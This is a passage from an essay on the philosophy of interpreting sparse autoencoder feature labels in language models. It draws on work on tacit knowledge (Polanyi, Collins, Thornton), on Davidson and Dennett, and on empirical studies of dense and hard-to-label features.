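The numbers do not apply directly to SAEs. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so it always has a top ten, whereas an SAE feature is zero on nearly all text. An SAE's directions are also learned in training rather than chosen at random. Experiments on untrained networks raise the same doubt about SAEs, though, and the advice to check a label on a different kind of text still applies.

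### Cutting up the printed page

An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up features, which can suggest that the activation is made of those features. Grindrod considers what would follow if meanings were made of features too. The meaning of "king" might then consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might have removed *ferocious* from the meaning of "lion" and added *cuddly*.

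He replies by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of A4 paper, with each sheet cut into ten columns of equal width. Many of the strips would be duplicates, and one strip could help to rebuild many different words. Those words would have something in common in their font and layout, but we would learn nothing from it about what they mean.

The two-dimensional example in the first section supports him, since either two features or one could rebuild the same activation exactly. A perfect reconstruction therefore does not show which parts an activation has, let alone whether those parts have meanings.

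The comparison also shows a weakness in steering as evidence. Suppose one strip holds the letter "b" in "bat". Replacing it with a strip that holds "c" turns "bat" into "cat", which changes the meaning, but the new strip itself doesn't mean anything related to animals, since putting it into "bore" gives "core". A single striking effect is therefore not enough evidence of what a feature means. The same change has to shift the meaning in the same way in many contexts, as it seems to have done when the steered Claude would talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge.

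An important difference between features and strips is that, for many features, a reader can predict further examples from the label. If somebody listed the words that contain a given strip, a reader who ignored the print would find nothing in common among them and could not predict the next word. Grindrod accepts that this difference is suggestive. His comparison shows that good reconstruction is no evidence for a label, but it does not undermine the tests that compared the Arabic feature with an independent measure of Arabic script.

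He raises another difficulty and does not resolve it. A feature can be active at any strength, but many words describe properties that do not come in degrees. If "royal" were a component of "king", it could be active at half strength, and it is unclear what being half royal would mean. An interpreter who takes the strength as a sign of how relevant royalty is adds that meaning too.

### Words that almost fit

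The vocabulary argument would hold even if researchers had unlimited passages to test. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They expect differences even where a human concept and a machine concept seem to match.

The best-known illustration of this view comes from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, a top player. Proponents of the view suggest that the program may have recognized a pattern that people had not thought of, though nobody has yet worked out what it was. There is better evidence from chess, where Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. The concepts were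 unfamiliar, but the players could learn them.

Hewitt and colleagues think this matters because understanding and controlling a model both depend on communication. People need words for a model's concepts to ask for more or less of something, and an existing word carries its usual meaning. They discuss a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity matched human judgements of sentiment reasonably well. "Sentiment neuron" seems a reasonable name at first, but it encourages researchers to see the human concept they were hoping for.

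For example, suppose a neuron agrees with human readers on 900 of 1,000 reviews, and the other 100 are all the sarcastic ones. "Sentiment" is then right 90% of the time overall and wrong every time on sarcasm. A person who disagreed with us about one review in ten would probably not fail in this way, so the familiar word hides the most useful thing to know about the neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a name of its own, to remind readers that they do not yet know where it differs from ours. (They also teach new words to models.)

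They then answer the objection that English already has all the words it needs, since a long enough description will do. They concede that this may be true for any concept, but say that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as if we had to describe a house each time we wanted to mention one. Their argument is therefore weaker than their title. It supports the claim that short labels made of familiar words will mislead people, but not the claim that a model has learned anything English can't express. Bricken and colleagues' feature for digits in base64 fits the weaker claim, because it can be explained in English, but the explanation takes a whole sentence about tokenizers.

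Feature labels are short by design, so the weaker claim is still an objection to them. Its force depends on how often the familiar word is wrong, which Hewitt and colleagues do not measure. Their strongest examples are programs that play games better than people do. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may be closer to ours. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will widen as models become superhuman.

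### Interpreting with one's own concepts

An interpreter can use only their own concepts. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, thought this was true of all interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he replaced Quine's translator with an interpreter who builds a theory of what a speaker's sentences mean, and rival theories always remain possible.

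Davidson compared assigning meanings to assigning numbers on a scale of measurement, an analogy that *Measuring the Mental* defends. For example, water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and people chose both scales. But once we have chosen Celsius, anyone who says that water boils at 20 degrees at sea level is wrong.

A label is a projection only if it could not have turned out wrong, so using the interpreter's words does not make it one. Under the standard Ronge and colleagues adopt, a label fails if the feature is not reliably active when the concept is present, or if changing the feature does not change the concept's part in the output. "Doses of medicine" would fail if the feature were inactive on insulin. In the BERT study, "song titles" did fail for neuron 221 when the researchers tried Wikipedia, which is evidence that labels can be false and so are not pure projections.

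Some labels come close to pure projection. The automated label for feature #3962, one of the four active on "growing", lists so many kinds of trigger that it is hard to think of a passage that would refute it. An interpreter can also defend a precise label by explaining away counterexamples. If the dose feature is active on the heading of a prescription, before any dose, the interpreter can say the model has inferred that a dose is coming. That may be true, but an interpreter who always accepts such explanations is no longer testing the label.

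Davidson's position also limits how alien a model's concepts could be. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts are radically different from their own. If researchers could not connect a feature to anything they understood, they would have no reason to call it a concept rather than noise. Hewitt and colleagues mainly claim that there are partial differences, which this argument does not rule out. We could find that a model's "sentiment" differs from ours on sarcastic reviews only if the two matched on many other reviews.

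Davidson's account of interpretation may not apply to features at all. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that attributing beliefs correctly requires attention to norms of coherence and rationality. His interpreter can therefore rule out many theories because they would make the speaker incoherent. A single feature makes no assertions and has no other beliefs to fit with, so an interpreter cannot use these norms to choose between "doses of medicine" and "parts of a course of treatment". The norms might apply to a whole model that answers questions, but the label describes one feature.

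A label that could be proved wrong can still mislead readers if nobody looks for the mistake. People and explainer models test a label against the alternatives they can think of, and both draw these from the same stock of familiar concepts. For example, nobody will try the sentence about butter unless they have thought that the feature might be about measuring things out.

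## The view that a label speaks to those who can use it

A reader can test a label only if they know how to apply it. To check the label "base64 that encodes plain text" against a new string, they have to know what base64 is and how to decode it. The string "SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=" fits the label because it decodes to "Hello world", but someone who has never come across base64 would see only sixteen meaningless characters. On the practice-relative view, the label makes something explicit only for a reader who can decode the string.

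This view draws on philosophers and sociologists who tried to explain what tacit knowledge is. They wrote about cooks, cyclists and physicists before SAE labels came into use, so applying their work to labels is a reconstruction.

### Telling and showing

A theory of tacit knowledge has to explain how something can be both tacit and knowledge. If nobody can say what a skilled person knows, it is unclear that the person knows anything, and if somebody can say it, it no longer seems tacit. In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton try to solve this puzzle by rejecting two principles, which Stephen Turner sets out in a review for the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2014). The first is that people can put all knowledge fully into words that do not depend on context, and the second is that there is some knowledge nobody can articulate. Gascoigne and Thornton hold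 instead that people can articulate everything they know, but sometimes only in a suitable context, by showing and pointing as well as talking.

Proponents of this view borrow an example from the philosopher John McDowell. Someone who sees a shade of colour but has no name for it can still point and say "that shade". The phrase would be useless in a telephone call to a paint shop, where "flat white" would work. But anyone looking at the sample knows exactly which shade is meant, and a name would add nothing about the colour.

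*Tacit knowledge second stab* (Thornton, 2020) applies the idea to making a white sauce. A cook can follow a recipe, or judge by eye when the sauce is *that* stiff and needs *that* much more milk. A cook who works by eye can teach the method by stirring, pointing and commenting. The lesson succeeds only if the learner has what Thornton calls "eyes to see", the ability to see from a few cases what to do in others.

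If people don't describe a skill while using it, that doesn't prove it can't be put into words. People who sort day-old chicks by sex reach about 95% accuracy after four to six weeks of training, and some writers have suggested that they cannot explain how they do it. Thornton replies that many of them learned with diagrams, which they stopped needing once the skill became automatic.

Turner thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton solve the puzzle by changing its terms. In an example they discuss, Susan points at John, who is cycling, and tells Hannah that this is a way for her to ride a bicycle. Hannah has learned something that Susan put into a sentence, but she still can't ride. John doesn't need any beliefs about what he is doing, and Turner remarks that he could be a chimpanzee for this purpose. Gascoigne and Thornton deny that knowledge and ability can generally be separated like this, since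 "Irina knows how to add" seems to imply that Irina can add. Turner still concludes that people who point pass on the ability to recognize a way of doing something, and that Gascoigne and Thornton have called explicit talk about "ways" tacit.

The objection is weaker against an account of labels than against an account of skill, because a reader of a label only needs to recognize which passages activate the feature, not do what the network does. However, Turner's distinction shows that this may teach the reader little, since a label could be a perfect guide to what a feature responds to without explaining how the network recognizes it.

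### A laser that would not lase

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass on this sort of knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968, but the design stayed secret until 1970. The device wasn't huge or expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. It suited a study of knowledge because a working laser was an obvious sign that a laboratory had learned the technique.

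Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes the result from one of Collins's later books. No scientist copied the laser from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. *Collins*, an online summary of Collins's work, adds that nobody succeeded when their informant was a "middle man" either.

Some lasers failed because a circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that builders who had only a diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from it to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, the tendency to resist sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a working laboratory made a metal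 frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Thornton doubts that the early builders had knowledge of the lead. They did not know that its inductance mattered, and their leads were short because they had copied a design with a short lead. Similarly, a reader who compared new base64 strings by eye with those that activate a feature might sort some of the new ones correctly without knowing why. Correct sorting is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a reader has understood a label.

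In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he says his earlier writings had confused. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, stays unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind, since anybody who knew about the lead could have mentioned it.

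Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what human bodies and brains can and can't do. Polanyi's formula for keeping a bicycle upright has the cyclist steer a curve with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this radius, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the life of a society. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and the criteria for right moves are collective. On this account, Taber describes individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Collins believes nobody will make this third kind of tacit knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together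 in one activity.

All three kinds of tacit knowledge can keep a reader from understanding a label. The explainer may not know that the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, in which case somebody can say so. A rule with 300 exceptions could be fully explicit and still be more than a person can keep in mind. A label such as "theft rationalization" depends on a shared sense of which excuses are honest, which no definition will give to a reader who lacks it. In each case, the limitation is in the reader. Collins would call what neural nets do "mechanism" rather than tacit knowledge.

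Collins counts bicycle riding as less tacit if a robot could ride by the formula, even for a cyclist who has never heard of the robot. Thornton objects that this is odd, because what a robot can do does not change the way the cyclist knows how to ride. Similarly, a good label makes explicit what a feature responds to, for people who can use the label, but it does not change the network. Nor does it show that the network grasps the distinction as the label's readers do.

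### Strings and signposts

Collins uses "string" for any piece of matter with a pattern in it, such as ink on paper, sound waves in air or marks on a beach. He wanted a word that meant almost nothing, because "symbol" and "icon" already suggest a meaning, and he was trying to explain how strings get one. On his account, a string has meaning only when somebody can interpret it in a usable way. A feature label is a string in this sense, and so is each passage that activates the feature.

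One argument for this view comes from Wittgenstein, in an example that Thornton discusses. A teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When told to go on in the same way, he replies that he is. The teacher can restate the rule or repeat the examples, but the pupil may understand these differently too. If every explanation needed an interpretation before it could guide anyone, that interpretation would need one as well, and no explanation would ever be enough.

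Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar argument that some know-how can't consist in grasping a statement. If all know-how did, people would also need to know how to grasp the statement, since they can do that well or badly. That would require grasping a second statement, and then a third, without end.

The automated label for one of the features active on "growing" in *Moby Dick* has the same problem. It begins "'Grow' and its inflections", and a reader may wonder whether "growth" counts. The explainer could add "forms of the verb only", but then the reader may wonder about "a growing child", where the word works as an adjective. Every clarification relies on a reader who knows how to apply it. Collins makes the same point about algebra. Pupils know that "x" written in chalk usually means the same as "x" in print, on any day of the week. Nobody teaches them this as a rule,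 and a list of every past use of "x" would not tell them how to use it next time.

Collins concluded that there is always a gap between the words of a rule and the right way to follow it, and that tacit knowledge fills the gap. Thornton, following McDowell, disagrees and thinks there is no gap for people who share the practice. A walker who grew up with signposts sees which way one points without choosing among interpretations. Without a custom of following signposts, though, nothing about the post itself favours going towards the tip of the arm over going the other way.

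Quine's linguist stood outside the language and had to choose a translation, but readers who already use the word "dose" do not normally choose between "doses of medicine" and "parts of a course of treatment". Wittgenstein observes that the possibility of a doubt in some circumstances does not mean that anyone did doubt. This is a fair description of how readers use labels, but it does not answer Quine's argument, because readers' habits do not show which of the two phrases gives the feature's content. Testing is also still necessary, because readers who all use the word "dose" in the same way may not know whether the feature will be active on "Inject insulin, 10 units" until somebody runs the passage through the model.

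Economists encountered the regress when they asked how much knowledge a firm can write down. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject and re-examines how economists use the terms "tacitness" and "codification". *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* disputes the suggestion that a message could include directions for its own use, citing Paul Duguid's point that such a message must either be entirely self-contained or rely on a separate "codebook" that makes its meaning clear.

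A codebook is itself a string, so its user must already know how to read it. With a page of explanation and a decoding program, a newcomer could be sorting base64 strings within the hour, but only because they can already read English and run a program.

### What a reader should be able to do

On this reconstruction, the label is a string, and the activating examples show what it refers to. A reader understands the label when they can sort new passages by whether they will activate the feature, and predict what the model will do if someone raises or lowers the feature's activation. A reader who knew Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature only as "business competition" might sort the passages correctly but fail to predict the effect of changing the activation.

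Withholding the examples from the scorer, as the standard pipeline does, is a sensible way to find out what the phrase conveys alone, but it is also like testing "that shade" over the telephone. A fuller test would vary the label and the examples separately. Suppose that readers sort 20 new passages, half of which activate the feature, so that guessing gets about 10 right. The scores here are invented:

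| Reader and label | Neither | Label only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, "base64 that encodes plain text" | 10 | 19 | 13 | 20 |
| Newcomer, the same label | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Literary critic, "excusing a friend in this tone" | 10 | 11 | 13 | 18 |

Nearly all of the programmer's score comes from the label. The label doesn't help the newcomer, who gets two more passages right with the examples, perhaps because encoded English tends to repeat certain runs of letters. Teaching the newcomer base64 would raise their scores to the programmer's level with the same label.

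Neither the phrase nor the examples help the critic much alone, but together they raise the score to 18. The critic learns from the phrase what to look for in the examples, which then show which tone is meant. Standard scoring would record 11 out of 20 and count the label as a failure, but in Gascoigne and Thornton's terms it is a success because it articulates something in a context. The practice-relative view therefore predicts that some labels with poor scores will work well for readers who also have the examples. Researchers could check this, but they would have to take the new passages from a different kind of text, for the reasons found in the BERT study.

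A label's score also depends on who reads it, and in standard scoring the reader is a language model. In *Making the Tacit Explicit*, Turner (2012) argues that people articulate tacit knowledge by constructing an explanation on the spot, for a particular audience, to repair an inference that has gone wrong. He rejects the idea that they store it as something like sentences and retrieve it when asked. If he is right, the best label depends on what its readers would otherwise get wrong. For example, the label for an "-ing" feature that isn't active on "morning" needs the word "verbs" only if readers would otherwise expect the feature to be active there.

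Giving examples differs from pointing in one respect. When Susan points at John, she means something by it, and she can correct Hannah if Hannah looks at the wrong cyclist. Nobody means anything by 40 passages that a program has selected. Readers can check a guess against the feature's activity, which can show that the guess was wrong but not what they missed.

Unlike the pupil who writes 1004, the feature also cannot make a mistake, even when it is active on an unexpected passage. Standards of correctness apply to the label and its readers, and people have to set them. Collins gives an example from baking, in which machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Researchers make the same kind of judgement when they decide how many misses a label may have before they call it wrong.

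### Whether this makes truth relative

Even if a label makes something explicit only to readers who share a practice, it is not true for some groups and false for others. "Base64 that encodes plain text" is useless to somebody who cannot decode base64, but it is not false for that person. If they apply it to a string that encodes part of a photograph, they have misapplied the label, and a programmer could show them why. The practice determines what people commit themselves to when they use a label's words, and the feature's activity on new passages determines whether the label is right.

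Two groups may use the same words differently. Suppose nurses count a vaccination as a dose of medicine and the lawyers drafting a statute do not. The two groups would then draw different predictions from the label "doses of medicine", which could be right under one usage and wrong under the other. This is ordinary ambiguity, since the groups are making different claims in the same words and either could understand the other's claim once somebody explained the usage.

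The objection is harder to answer when a whole group has lax standards and explains away every miss. Any pattern of activity would then fit the group's label, just as Wittgenstein's interlocutor worries that anything he does will, on some interpretation, fit the rule. A practice supplies standards only if its members sometimes have to admit that a label has failed, for instance because they wrote down their predictions before looking at the activity. The reply to the charge of relativism is sound for groups that work this way, but a group can share a practice without working this way.

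Turner doubts that a shared practice exists to supply the standards. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* that people who make claims like Collins's use evidence about social interaction to support conclusions about something collective. Gulick reports in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* Turner's earlier conclusion that practices are best explained as individual habits. If so, two readers might each follow their own habits, agree about the label "doses of medicine" on 100 passages, and disagree on the next.

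The test by use can still work despite this, because it does not depend on why readers agree. Researchers can measure how much readers agree with one another and how well their predictions match the feature. They need both measurements because agreement alone is weak evidence. In the BERT study, both annotators usually saw patterns even along random directions.

### The complaint that explicit knowledge is the wrong ideal

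Meek, an admirer of Polanyi, raises a different objection in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of Gascoigne and Thornton's book of the same title. Meek argues that they accept the ideal they set out to challenge, because they treat explicit knowledge as the standard and then try to show that tacit knowledge meets it by having content that people can articulate.

Polanyi thought that all knowing involves relying on some things to attend to others. A reader relies on the words of a sentence to attend to what it is about, and loses track of the meaning when stopping to look at one word. On this view, a statement that nobody relies on is not an ideal case of knowledge. Meek compares it to a hammer lying on a table instead of in a carpenter's hand. People can know something without putting into words what they rely on. They may be able to do so afterward, often usefully, but not while they are relying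 on it.

Thornton thinks Polanyi generalized too far. A person may recognize the colour of a patch without relying on anything else, and then there is no informative answer to how they did it. Even when there is an answer, they may be attending to exactly what matters. Someone who recognizes a raincoat by the look of its sleeve can be looking closely at the sleeve and lack only the tailoring terms to describe it.

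Holders of the practice-relative view judge a label by whether readers can use it, which fits Meek's account rather well. Her complaint would be serious if they treated the label as the goal. A researcher who has worked with a model for months may raise and lower a feature while thinking only about the output, and hardly notice the label's wording. If the researcher predicts the effects correctly, that counts as understanding under this test, though it would not under one that required a fuller description of the feature.

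Some jobs still require explicit labels. Someone who switches off a feature and has to justify the decision to colleagues or a regulator cannot rely on a feel for the feature that the others lack, and needs an explanation in words that they can check. This is compatible with Meek's view that explicitness is not an ideal for knowledge in general.

Meek also recalls Polanyi's claim that we say more than we know. An interpreter who had read only the English passages that activate Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature, and labeled it "the Golden Gate Bridge", would have implied, without thinking about it, that the feature also responds to Greek sentences about the bridge and photographs of it. Experiments confirmed that it does. Readers could have predicted this from the label only if they knew which bridge it named, and could not have predicted it from a list of the passages the interpreter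 had read.

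## The view that some of what a network has learned cannot be put into words

The reporting, projection and practice-relative views disagree about whose concepts a label expresses, but all three allow that everything a network has learned could have a good label. The inexpressibility view holds that some of it has none. Its supporters can cite older arguments about skill and meaning, and the large amount of network activity that researchers have tried and failed to label.

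### Clues that nobody can describe while using them

Meek stresses that people cannot put a clue into words while they are relying on it, and this point gives Polanyi's slogan its strong sense. Someone driving a friend to the airport can talk philosophy all the way. If the driver starts to describe how hard to press the pedal, they attend to the pressure and rely on something else instead, so there is always something they have not said.

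The driver may always leave some clue unsaid and still be able to describe each clue at one time or another, just as a hospital can always have some nurse off duty even though every nurse works. Meek accepts that the driver could also teach the passenger to drive. Polanyi's account therefore supports the claim that no statement of what somebody knows is complete, but it does not show that anything must stay unsaid.

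The account also fits networks badly. Using the clue keeps the driver from describing it, but a researcher who labels a feature is not using that feature. An SAE is more like a pressure gauge that a passenger could use to record what the driver's foot is doing without disturbing the drive. Readers of a label rely on clues of their own, as the practice-relative view holds, but those clues concern how to use words, not what the network has learned.

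### A chess program that brings its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in *Brainstorms* (1978) that suits networks better. A designer of chess programs told him that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program stored many things explicitly, but none of them meant anything like "bring the queen out early". The tendency came from how its parts worked together.

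Dennett later called this kind of representation tacit. A system represents something explicitly if a working part of it encodes that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet encodes a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but no part encodes it. Some representation has to be tacit, for a reason much like Ryle's. A program that looks up the rule for moving knights still has to apply it, and if applying each rule required looking up another, the program would never make a move.

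This matters for labels because, if the strong feature hypothesis were true, a long enough list of labels would describe the whole model. According to that hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of features affecting other features, and each feature is a direction with a meaning that a person could understand in isolation. The experiments on Arabic script support only the weaker claim that networks store some things as directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) mentions the argument that there is evidence only for such a weak version of the hypothesis.

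Critics of the strong hypothesis suggest that networks may represent some of what they have learned tacitly. For example, a program might rank one move above another after searching thousands of continuations. Some number in the program records the ranking, but the program may not record what was better about the move. A feature could also exist and still be hard to label. A network going through a list step by step might keep a count of the steps. If that count matched nothing in the input or output text, an explainer given only passages of text would find no pattern in it.

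Both cases can be put into words. The designer described the queen's habit in one short English sentence, and a programmer who had traced the computation could label the counter. The queen example is instead a problem for the assumption that everything true of a model appears as the label of some feature. Someone could search a complete list of labels for "brings its queen out early", find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the program had no such habit.

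When no feature has the expected label, the model may represent the thing tacitly, or the SAE may have missed it. Chess is a good place to find out which, because researchers know what is on the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a language model trained on records of chess games. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at recovering the board from the model's activations. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the same task and 0.48 on a stricter measure of whether single features matched single facts about the board, where probes again scored 0.98. SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01 and 0.11, respectively.

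The model had therefore learned facts about the board and stored them as directions, but the SAE had no separate feature for many of them. This gap came from the method, since the researchers had English names for all these facts before they started. They also tested 15 concepts from chess strategy. For six of these, even the probes scored below 0.95, and the SAEs also did worst on these six. The model might represent them tacitly, as Dennett's program did, or it might not have learned them well.

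### Meaning that lies in relations

Another argument for the inexpressibility view starts from holism, the idea that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Grindrod and two co-authors hold that a model captures a word's meaning in these relations of proximity, not in the word's position. Two models whose spaces have different numbers of dimensions can therefore capture "salt" in the same way, to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both.

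SAE features would threaten this picture if word meanings were built from them, but Grindrod argues that they are not. He takes one reason from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the meaning of "red" were *colour* plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning too. But anything that distinguishes red things from all others already picks out coloured things, so *colour* adds nothing to it. Grindrod also points out that a dictionary can have tens of millions of features, far more than a language has words, so the SAE is not forced to find basic parts. He concludes that features are units of meaning on a par with words and belong in the same network of similarities.

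If he is right, a label for one feature leaves out most of its content. One of the features he lists, from a dictionary of about 16,000, is labeled "references to salt in various contexts". That label doesn't describe how similar the feature is to each of the others. The dictionary has about 134 million pairs of features, and no label describes any of them.

However, a computer can print all 134 million similarities, even though they are too many for a person to say. The label also conveys more than it states, because the reader's word "salt" has neighbours of its own. By Grindrod's test for comparing two models, the label should convey the feature's content to the extent that the feature's neighbours match the word's. Most readers will understand the feature fairly well if it lies near others for pepper and brine, but the same label will mislead them if it lies near features for winter and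 roads. Holism therefore gives us a reason to expect labels to be partly right and a way to measure how far, but this is far from showing that some of what a network has learned cannot be put into words.

Grindrod says his conclusion holds only if features are countable. A feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is another. If every direction were a meaningful feature, there would be infinitely many, and he finds it hard to see how they could be nodes in a network. This would also be a problem for his account because it compares meanings by their nearest neighbours. No point on a continuous line has a nearest neighbour, since another point is always closer.

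He replies that our intuitions about meaning suggest a space that is at least partly discrete. We should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together in one of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. He accepts that some meanings, such as the meaning of "tall", look continuous.

Such exceptions may be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that networks arrange many concepts along curves or surfaces (manifolds). An SAE can capture a curve with a small group of features that together can reach every point on it, or with many features that each cover one stretch.

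For example, suppose a model arranged hues in a circle and an SAE covered the circle with twelve features, which might be labeled "orange-red", "orange" and so on. Halfway between two neighboring features there would be another hue, contrary to Grindrod's intuition about salt. None of the twelve labels would include the fact that hues form a circle, which might be the most important thing the model had learned about them. That fact can be put into English as "hue, arranged in a circle", but this phrase describes the group of features, and the standard pipeline doesn't try to label groups. Grindrod could perhaps meet his condition by counting whole curves as nodes, though he would then have to explain how similar one curve is to another.

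### Features with low label scores

The philosophical arguments do not settle whether any particular thing in a network is inexpressible. Features that have proved hard to label are the obvious candidates, but a label can score low for several reasons. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a low score does not show whether the SAE produced a bad feature or the explainer wrote a bad label for a good one.

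*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a variant of the SAE that finds more high-scoring features than competing methods, and also more low-scoring ones. It calls the low-scoring features "non-literal", because neither the tokens that activate them nor the tokens they promote explain them, and treats them as proof that the method extracts more from the model. But a feature that responded to nothing in particular would also score low, so researchers need other evidence that a low-scoring feature means anything before they can show that its meaning is non-literal.

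One such sign is sensitivity, or how reliably a feature is active on new text written to resemble its examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight randomly chosen features with high sensitivity and low label scores, and reports that such features tend to look interpretable. A person looking at the examples could see a pattern that the automated label had missed. This suggests that the features could be put into words but had not been yet, although eight is a small sample and nobody measured how interpretable they were.

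In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which passages activate it. In their test, a participant saw five passages and no label, and had to pick out the one passage that did not activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

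These results fit Polanyi's example of the face, since people can recognize a feature's passages before anyone has described them. But the results do not show that nobody could describe those passages. A participant who picks the right passage may have silently thought "the others are all about money", and Paulo and Belrose did not ask participants what they were thinking. A score below 30% also does not show that a feature has no recognizable pattern, because people saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature on average. Someone who would be right 45% of the time in the long run has about a one in ten chance of getting two or fewer right out of ten.

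Other low label scores may come from the SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared features that are active on a short prompt but turn off when an adjective is added with features that stay active and with random features. In groups of up to 100, the features that turned off had a weak but recurring tendency to have the lowest average label scores. If an SAE turns a feature off when "dog" becomes "brown dog", the feature may be hard to label because it has no stable pattern to describe.

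### Features that are active much of the time

SAEs are meant to produce features that are rarely active, but some features, which researchers call dense, are active on a tenth or even half of all tokens. An explainer has almost nothing to summarize when a feature is active on so many unrelated passages. Researchers therefore suspected that dense features were a by-product of training, and some tried to remove them.

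Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training alone produces dense features, using the small model Gemma 2 2B. They took all the features of one SAE that were active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the part of the model's activations that lies along those features' directions, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training alone produced dense features, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had almost none. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. So the model's activations contain something that makes SAEs learn dense features.

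Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE feature cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can go both up and down. An explainer that labels each feature separately therefore sees only half of what varies. Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense features into six classes:

| Class | What the features follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
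| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | Apparently, one of the topics in the current text | Raising the feature moves the continuation towards that topic |
| Nullspace | For some of them, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing them changes that uncertainty |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens they affect most share a first letter |
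| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Classification score of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 for one pair |

One pair of the nullspace features, which had looked like the best candidates for something inexpressible, can be described in ordinary English as tracking how unsure the model is. The pair's activity closely follows how widely the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens, and removing the pair made the predictions less spread out. Nobody had found this description because the usual ways of labelling a feature rely on the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes. For nullspace features, the passages show no clear pattern and the tokens are mostly oddities that the model rarely saw in training. Other nullspace features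 had hardly any effect when removed, and what they do remains unclear.

The context-binding features are harder to describe. One pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers raised one feature of the pair and asked a language model whether the continuation was closer to the passages that activate that feature or to those that activate the other. The answer was "unclear" about 4% of the time when the passages came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

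Any label that names a fixed topic would be wrong for such a feature. A label could still describe the feature's role, such as "whichever of the two current topics is in play", just as we can explain how people use the word "this" although it has no fixed object. The label resembles McDowell's "that shade" in that a reader who also had the text could work out the topic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might instead represent something general and very hard to interpret, although the steered text was about quite specific ideas.

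They explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary ones. An SAE can also mix two quantities that the model tracks all the time. Suppose these are the position in the sentence, p, and the model's uncertainty, q. An SAE could learn p + q and p − q instead and reconstruct both quantities just as well, because half the sum of these features is p and half their difference is q. Neither feature would have a sensible label, even though "position" and "uncertainty" are easy to say.

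### The part that the dictionary does not rebuild

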